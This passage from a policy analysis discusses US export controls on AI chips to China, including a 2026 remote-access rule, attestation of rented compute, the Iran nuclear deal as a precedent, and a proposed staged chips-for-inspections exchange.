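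Under case-by-case review, officials could approve a rental if the customer agreed to conditions such as a cap on chip-hours or regular audits. However, the Bureau's stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so an application to train a large model would probably fail.

Applicants will also find it hard to predict what officials want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. McGuire called this unprecedented and told The Wall Street Journal that the Commerce Department, which includes the Bureau, had resisted publishing the rule "to the bitter end".

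### Effects on the market

Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026).

Investors reacted quickly to the rule, and shares in MN Holdings, a Malaysian company exposed to data centres, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). But the rule was not the only cause of the downturn. Three days before the Bureau released the text, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled (Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working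 with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). American and Singaporean authorities were already investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and investors were expecting new controls.

A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity signed for in South-East Asia "may not happen". This overstates the loss of real demand because, the manager said, operators had signed up for large amounts of electricity partly to lock in the price, and had reserved half of it for Chinese customers who might not come. A property consultant in Johor said investors had not left but had become warier of projects that depended on Chinese customers.

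Nobody has published an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies will lose. If they lose a lot, an offer from Washington to let them rent chips becomes more valuable.

### A condition on use that already exists

The exemption for recommender systems sets a condition on how chips are used. Suppose a Chinese shopping company rents 5,000 H100s at an existing data centre in Johor. The data centre needs no licence if the company uses the chips to recommend products to customers, but does need one if the company uses them to train a chatbot. The Bureau made this exemption because it considers recommender systems less of a threat to national security. Washington has therefore accepted that a Chinese company may use advanced chips for some purposes and not others, so its policy is not one of pure denial.

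The difficulty is telling what the chips are being used for. A deployed recommender system answers huge numbers of small requests, and its traffic rises and falls with shoppers' daily activity. Training a large language model keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks, with heavy traffic between them. The data centre's operator could see this difference without reading the customer's data.

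An honest operator could therefore catch a crude breach. But recommender systems need training too, and some newer ones use the same kind of neural network as language models, so their training can look similar. The company could also run recommendations by day and train a chatbot at night. To rule that out, someone would have to know which software the chips were running.

### How attested use would work

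Attestation could supply that evidence. In attestation, the hardware produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running. Cloud companies already offer this to reassure customers that nobody is spying on their work. The same reports could show a checker, such as the cloud company or an inspector, that the customer is keeping to the terms. The process would have five steps.

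1. The cloud company checks the customer's identity. It asks for registration documents, traces the owners up to the ultimate parent, and looks at who is paying.
2. The customer's software loads into a protected area of the chip and server. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such an area since the H100. Other software on the machine, including the cloud company's own, cannot read what is inside.
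3. The hardware calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software. It adds a random number that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and signs the result with a secret key built in at the factory. The server's main processor produces part of this report, because much of the customer's software starts there.
4. The checker confirms that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, then compares the hash with a list of permitted programs.
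5. If the hash is on the list, the checker releases a digital key that the software needs to unlock its data. If it isn't, the checker refuses and the job cannot start.

The checker could ask for new reports at random times to catch a customer that switches programs later. If the shopping company used its chips for a forbidden program 10% of the time, the checker would have a 96% chance of catching it at least once with 30 random reports.

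These reports can establish which code ran, because changing even one character of a program changes its hash. They are much less useful for showing what a general-purpose program was used to do. The same training software can produce a model that diagnoses illness or one that finds weaknesses in banks' computer systems, depending on the data. If the permitted list includes general training software, nearly any model could pass.

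A stricter list could help. It might include only a recommender program that accepts purchase records and returns product rankings. For training, the checker could also require a hash of the data, after an independent reviewer had examined the data. This would show which data went into the model, but no report from the chip can show what the owner will do with the model later. A model that is good at writing software, for example, is useful to both a bank and a hacker.

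Attestation is stronger for rented chips than for chips in China because the customer never has physical access to them. Someone who has the chip in a laboratory might extract its secret key and forge reports. A customer in Shanghai who rents a machine in Johor cannot do that unless the operator helps.

### Washington's objections

Renting keeps the chips outside China, but the models trained on them can easily be copied there. A model trained in Johor is as capable as one trained in Guizhou. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy to China in about 20 minutes. Ending the service after that would prevent China from training its next model on the rented chips, but China would keep the model it had already copied.

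The checker could instead keep the finished model inside the protected area, where the customer could use it over the network but never download it. Cutting off the service would then also end the customer's access to the model. This would give Washington much more leverage, so few Chinese companies would agree to it.

Renting chips for harmless uses can also free up chips for dangerous ones. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in China and uses 4,000 of them for shopping recommendations and the rest for training. If it moves the recommendations to rented chips in Malaysia, it can use all 10,000 for training. The company would still meet every condition on the rented chips, and no attestation in Malaysia would reveal the change. The recommender exemption already allows this. An agreement could prevent it only by covering the chips in China too.

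Evasion through shell companies is the more immediate problem. The rule requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a company registered in Singapore may have owners who hold shares on someone else's behalf, or may be formally independent and resell everything it rents to Chinese buyers. If customer checks catch a shell company 80% of the time, a Chinese buyer that tries five of them has about a 67% chance of getting at least one through, unless the cloud companies warn one another.

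American officials can punish the companies they identify. In late November they blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, and the Malaysian government told data centres not to host or serve them. But the people behind a shell company can register another. Attestation would help because a permitted list limits what the chips do, whoever the customer is. It would do nothing, however, if a complicit operator did not ask for the reports.

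### Beijing's objections

The November rule is a good reason not to depend on rented chips. A Chinese company that was renting lawfully learned in mid-November that its supplier would have only 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, so even past customers may not know whether their rentals were lawful.

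A sudden cut-off would disrupt a running service more than a training run. A company in the middle of training a model could save its progress and continue elsewhere, though moving from Nvidia to Huawei chips would take a lot of work. A company serving a million users from rented chips would have to find other chips at once or leave those users without the service.

Secrecy is another concern. The protected area would keep the cloud company from reading the customer's data or model, which is better than an ordinary rental. But the customer would still have to trust Nvidia, an American chip designer, because it builds in the keys and writes the updates. Beijing has already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in the H20. The checker would also need to know what each permitted program does, and the program's code may contain valuable training methods. A reviewer whom both sides trusted could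 examine the code in private and pass on only its hash.

Chinese law creates further obstacles. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. This ban could apply to an American export officer's request for records kept in Hangzhou. The Personal Information Protection Law of the same year restricts sending personal data abroad, and large transfers can require a government security assessment.

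Because of these concerns, Chinese companies have the most reason to rent computing power for training language models, the use that Washington most wants to prevent. Training mostly on public text involves less personal data, and the company keeps the model if the service ends. Recommendations for shoppers in China are an exempt use, but they rely on personal data that Chinese law makes hard to export, and a sudden cut-off would badly disrupt them. The easiest case for both governments is probably a Chinese retailer that serves shoppers in Thailand, since the data comes from abroad and the use is exempt.

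### Would a neutral country help?

The two governments might put rented chips in a country that both trusted. That country's officials could check customers' identities, keep the permitted list and read the attestation reports, then tell both governments only whether each customer had complied. Chinese companies could then rent chips without showing their code to an American firm, and American officials would not have to rely on an operator paid by Alibaba. Location checks would also be easier than in China, because inspectors could install their own servers nearby.

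A neutral host would do less to prevent sudden cut-offs. The American rule applies to data centres anywhere, and it covers American chips that a foreign company has built into its own machines. Washington could not easily seize chips in a neutral country, but it could stop deliveries of new ones and blacklist the operator. The Bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. A host government would therefore take a large risk by promising to keep serving China during a dispute.

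The countries that now host the chips have not been neutral. Malaysia's trade minister told data centres to comply with the American rule the day before it took effect. Singapore's ministries consulted companies about the cost, but repeated that they did not condone evading other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Both responses were sensible for small trading countries. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved projects, compared with 38 billion from China.

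Malaysia might still become a more independent inspector. On 12 November its government said it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of advanced chips, according to the Korean news site inews24. If Malaysian inspectors collected attestation reports under their own law, China might object less than it would to American inspectors. But Malaysia earns more when its data centres are full, so the US government would want to verify some of the reports itself.

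Beijing could rely on a neutral site only if Washington promised not to close it without notice and a stated reason. The host could not make that promise for Washington. American companies could make the promise more believable by training some of their own models at the site under the same checks, because Washington would then also lose something if the site closed. They have no reason to do so yet, since at home they can use as many chips as they can afford.

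## How could denial be turned into conditional access?

The United States has already sold China some AI chips on conditions, under a rule it issued in January 2026. Those conditions protect American supply and exclude military users, but they don't require any commitment on AI safety. An offer of chips in exchange for inspections would need different conditions, and China would have to believe that its access would last.

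### The rule of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X are eligible. Nvidia's newer B300 is far too powerful to qualify.

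The exporter has to certify several things.

- Supply: the sale will not delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American customers.
- Volume: China's total will not exceed 50% of what American customers have received of the same chip, measured in TPP since it went on sale.
- Users: no military or weapons programme will use the chips, in person or remotely. The buyer must explain how it checks its own customers.
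- Trained models: a cloud company will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the application, unless the Bureau agrees.
- Testing: an independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than declared.

If American customers had received 1.6 million H200s, for example, China could get 800,000. The cap is based on sales since launch, so it stops growing once Americans move to newer chips. A Chinese company therefore could not count on steady supplies.

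The 25% payment to the US government does not appear in the rule. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes it as a tariff on chips that enter the United States before going on to China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the testing requirement brings it through US customs. The payment probably takes this form because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

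The rule doesn't require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or limit their training runs, and it doesn't require the Chinese government to promise anything. The condition on weights comes closest to a safety measure. Read literally, it could stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model trained on these chips, but the company could still train any model for its own use.

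The rule does show that a legal mechanism for conditional access exists. The Bureau could add to the same list a duty to report large training runs. It could also remove the whole list quickly, since the rule took effect on the day it was published, without a public comment period.

### What was sold

From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to ship more than 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Together, the approved chips can perform about as many calculations per second as the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

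Few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. In July the head of the Bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of the H200 had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China had its own import licences, and James reported in August that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping H200s without explaining why.

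Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that would pay for 80,000 chips, so most of the chips in Hong Kong were probably not part of that quarter's sales. An American licence was of little use unless Beijing also allowed the import. An agreement to supply China with chips would therefore need China to promise to let them in, unless the chips stayed abroad and Chinese companies rented them.

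The approvals also raised doubts about how well the Commerce Department vets buyers. Four companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, received approval for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire questioned whether the department had done any serious security review. It replied that the rule imposes significant extra requirements. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that officials had cleared a Beijing company with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

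If these reports are right, the written conditions were stricter than the checks used to enforce them. The government also collected a quarter of the value of the sales it was reviewing. A safety agreement would need a reviewer with less at stake in the outcome.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The closest precedent for trading economic relief for inspections is the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It began with a smaller interim deal in November 2013. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20% and diluted part of its stock. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments over six months, which limited what either side could lose if the other cheated.

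The final agreement also went in steps.

1. In October 2015 it took formal effect, and Iran began to dismantle equipment.
2. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium.
3. On the same day, the United States, the European Union and the UN lifted their main nuclear sanctions.
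4. The limits on enrichment would then expire in stages, mostly 10 to 15 years after the agreement.

Iran had to curb its nuclear programme before it received sanctions relief, and that relief depended on a report from the IAEA instead of a judgement by Washington. The inspectors repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the main limits, although it slightly exceeded its heavy water allowance twice in 2016. President Trump still withdrew from the deal in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and regional conduct.

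Iran's national airline had ordered 180 aircraft from Boeing and Airbus and had received three, all from Airbus, when Washington revoked the licences. Airbus needed American permission because its aircraft contain American parts, much as chips made in Taiwan fall under American rules. Iran stayed within the nuclear limits for about another year, then began to exceed them. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60% and restricting inspections.

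The agreement did have a strong penalty for Iranian cheating, called snapback. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions. The United States tried to use snapback in 2020, but nearly all the Council's members rejected the attempt because the US had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany used it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China disputed the legality. The sanctions did not bring back inspections. Inspectors had been unable to account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

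Snapback protected the countries that gave relief. Iran had no comparable protection when the United States withdrew, and could only restart the nuclear work it had stopped. Chinese officials know this history well, because China helped negotiate the deal and in 2019 Washington sanctioned a subsidiary of the Chinese shipping company Cosco for carrying Iranian oil.

American relief lasted a little over two years in an agreement meant to run for more than ten. A supplier with such a record has trouble selling access, and it may also invite cheating. Let G be what China would gain by breaking an agreement, d the chance of detection and V the value of the future access it would lose. Cheating pays if

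G > dV.

Suppose access is worth 4 a year to China, the gain from cheating (G) is 10, and the chance of detection (d) is 0.5. If China expects ten more years of access, the value of that access (V) is 40, so the expected loss from cheating is 20, which is more than the gain. If China expects Washington to leave after three years, V is only 12 and the expected loss falls to 6, so China would gain by cheating. Better inspections could make up for some of this, but d would have to rise above 0.83 to deter cheating.

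### A staged exchange

The schedule below illustrates how an exchange could start small and grow. Neither government has proposed it. Quantities are in H100-equivalents.

| Stage | Exchange | Who moves first | What can be reversed | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. July to December 2027 | Both governments declare every data centre with more than 10,000 | Both at once | Nothing, since each side keeps what it has learned | Each government, using satellites and sales records |
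| 2. January to June 2028 | Four Chinese companies rent 3,000 each in South-East Asia | The United States | The rentals, but not models already trained | The host country, from attestation reports |
| 3. July 2028 to June 2029 | Rentals rise by up to 250,000 a quarter after inspections | China, before each increase | The rentals, but not what inspectors have seen | Joint inspection teams, with a panel for disputes |
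| 4. From July 2029 | Both countries limit training runs to 10²⁷ operations | Both on the same day | The limits, but not the time lost | A permanent joint body |

In stage one, neither government would want to publish its list first, because the other could then adjust its own. They could exchange hashes of their lists, then the lists themselves. If a government changed its list after seeing the other's, the new list would not match the hash it had already sent.

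Washington would take the first risk in stage two, but the risk would be small because 3,000 H100s, even running at full speed on 8-bit numbers, would fall just short of 10²⁶ operations in six months. Attestation would be needed to ensure that the four companies did not pool their chips. The trial would also show Beijing whether American officials kept licences in place during an unrelated dispute.

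In stage three, each government would visit five of the other's declared data centres, chosen at random, every quarter. If China had 50 sites and had misreported five, inspectors would have about a 42% chance of visiting at least one misreported site in a quarter and an 89% chance within a year. The rentals would have to grow quickly, because Huawei might make a million H100-equivalents in 2028, and an offer of 12,000 would not be enough to justify opening its customers' data centres to inspectors.

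Suppose that in February 2029, when Chinese companies are renting 500,000 chips, inspectors visit a data centre in Guizhou that declared 20,000 Ascend chips and count 26,000. The undeclared 6,000 are a breach, but they might be a late delivery, a clerical mistake or part of a hidden project.

1. On the first day, the next increase goes on hold and Chinese customers stop all training on the rented chips. Services that already have users keep running.
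2. China has 30 days to declare the extra chips, show where they came from and admit inspectors to two more sites of their choice. If it does, training resumes.
3. If it does not, the rentals fall to 250,000. The panel, with one American, one Chinese and a chair from a third country, can stop the cut only by a majority vote.
4. After 90 days without an explanation, the rentals fall back to 12,000 and stage four does not begin.

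The pause in training matters because 500,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two and a half days. A 30-day grace period without a pause would leave time for about a dozen training runs of that size. Because services keep running during the pause, the first penalty is mild enough to impose on suspicion.

The schedule relies on rentals because if the United States had sold the 500,000 chips, it could have withheld only the next shipment.

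China would need protection too. If Washington cut the rentals without a finding by the panel, China could suspend inspections immediately, and operators could owe Chinese customers six months of prepaid service, which would give those customers time to move their users to other chips. A determined president could still order the operators to close the accounts.

The last step is the hardest, because by mid-2029 China would have admitted inspectors for a year, and Washington might keep their findings and then refuse to limit its own companies. American developers could give notice of their largest training runs from stage two onwards, so that China received something besides compute before the last step. The schedule is also slow. If Amodei is right that the critical period falls between 2026 and 2030, most of it would pass before any limit applied.

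### Keeping safety and chips apart

Several researchers would not attempt such an exchange. They would leave the controls alone and cooperate separately on incidents and testing.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls for regular meetings between technical experts on a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests for these dangers and reduces them, without making its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander reject any trade of chips for Chinese restraint on open models. The analyst Paul Triolo has suggested using the talks to agree on red lines, which they consider too ambitious for now.

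*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls a similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan's main objection to bargaining is that making AI safe is a complex problem that keeps changing, so a government that works on it only as a concession will do it badly. This is a good argument about testing and research, where an unwilling participant can comply without making a real effort. It is weaker for limits that an inspector can check by counting. Taiwan gave up its nuclear weapons programme under pressure, and the result did not depend on Taiwan wanting to give it up.

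Sharing safety methods also carries risks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of how well a model can hack could also help train models to hack better, and that research into how models work has occasionally led to more efficient ones. It therefore favors engagement on less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting, on which China already has rules that Americans could learn from. Sheehan is more willing to share techniques. He would probably want even an adversary to adopt one that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable.

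The main advantage of separate tracks is that they can start now. The incident channel agreed in September fits this approach because it doesn't require either government to trust the other's promises about chips. Even so, RAND argues that contact between experts before a crisis makes later cooperation easier. American and Soviet specialists had such contact before the United States shared its nuclear weapon locks, while a lack of contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan.

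But separate tracks would leave both countries free to train any model they liked, without data centre inspections. Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough. It could run alongside a staged exchange if different officials handled the two and a dispute over rentals did not close the incident channel.

### The proposals compared

The table compares the main proposals with the existing rule. It covers Chips for Peace, the Secure Chips Agreement and the draft superintelligence agreement only in outline.

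| Proposal | Offer to China | Demand | Judge | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 rule | H200-class chips | No military users, no harm to American supply | US Commerce Department | No licence |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips | Chip tracking and regulation of large training runs | An international AI agency | No chips until China complies |
| Chips for Peace | Chips and shared benefits, if China may join | Safety rules and help in restraining outsiders | A central body and other members | Expulsion and loss of supplies |
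| Draft superintelligence agreement | Chips, a joint veto and equal limits on American AI | Low training limits and close monitoring | A technical body under a joint council | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| Maximum pressure | Modest limits on American AI | Limits on Chinese AI | Largely the United States, using its better AI | Retaliation from a stronger position |
| Separate tracks | Information on risks and testing | Nothing in exchange | Nobody | An end to the talks |
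| Staged exchange | Rented compute, then equal limits | Declarations, inspections, then limits | Joint teams and a panel | Smaller rentals |

The existing rule is the only one of these arrangements that offers China chips today, and its requirements concerning AI itself are the weakest. Only the draft agreement and the staged exchange give China a formal role in judging its own compliance, which makes them easier for Beijing to accept but harder to defend in Washington.

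### Obstacles in Congress

Congress has been moving towards denial. In December 2025, after Trump approved H200 sales, Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act, which would give lawmakers 30 days to review sales of chips at least as capable as the H20 to US adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) compares the bill to congressional oversight of arms sales. Mast's committee approved it 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026).

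By July, lawmakers were trying to add this bill and two others to the annual defence bill, which Beijing called a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The version before Congress in December would impose the 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips and let lawmakers block licences for other advanced chips. Faisal reports that it also targets Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad and would give allies 150 days to align their controls on chipmaking tools.

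If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would run until at least June 2028. Stage two rentals could use H200s, but stage three rentals would need newer chips, and the remote access provision might block rentals in both stages. The 18-month wait also sets no conditions for China, which could do nothing to shorten it and would have no obligations when it ended.

Members of both parties would resist an exchange. In April Mast and the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee called for "ending Beijing's access to U.S. and allied technology" (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). At a hearing on smuggled chips on 3 December, Tim Scott said the door on advanced chips for China "must be slammed shut" and the key thrown away (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's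 former chief executive of putting profit before national security and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). She supports all three bills.

A president might therefore want to bypass Congress, as President Obama did when he chose not to submit the Iran nuclear deal as a treaty. In September 2015, 58 senators supported advancing a resolution to reject the deal, two short of the 60 needed. The deal survived, but the next president could leave it without a vote in Congress. A law that permitted rentals, and ended them only after a confirmed breach, would be harder to pass, but a later president would also find it harder to abandon.

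The Jackson-Vanik amendment of 1974 is an older model for such a law. It denied normal tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration, but let the president waive the penalty year by year. China traded under these waivers from 1980 until Congress made its normal tariff status permanent two decades later. Congress could similarly keep the chip ban but allow a waiver for rentals while China met its obligations under each stage.

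Lawmakers would have reason to distrust the waiver. In 1993 President Clinton made renewal of China's most-favored-nation trade status depend on progress in human rights, then renewed it the next year although China had not met all the conditions. After the H200 approvals, Congress would probably want someone other than the Commerce Department to certify that China was complying.
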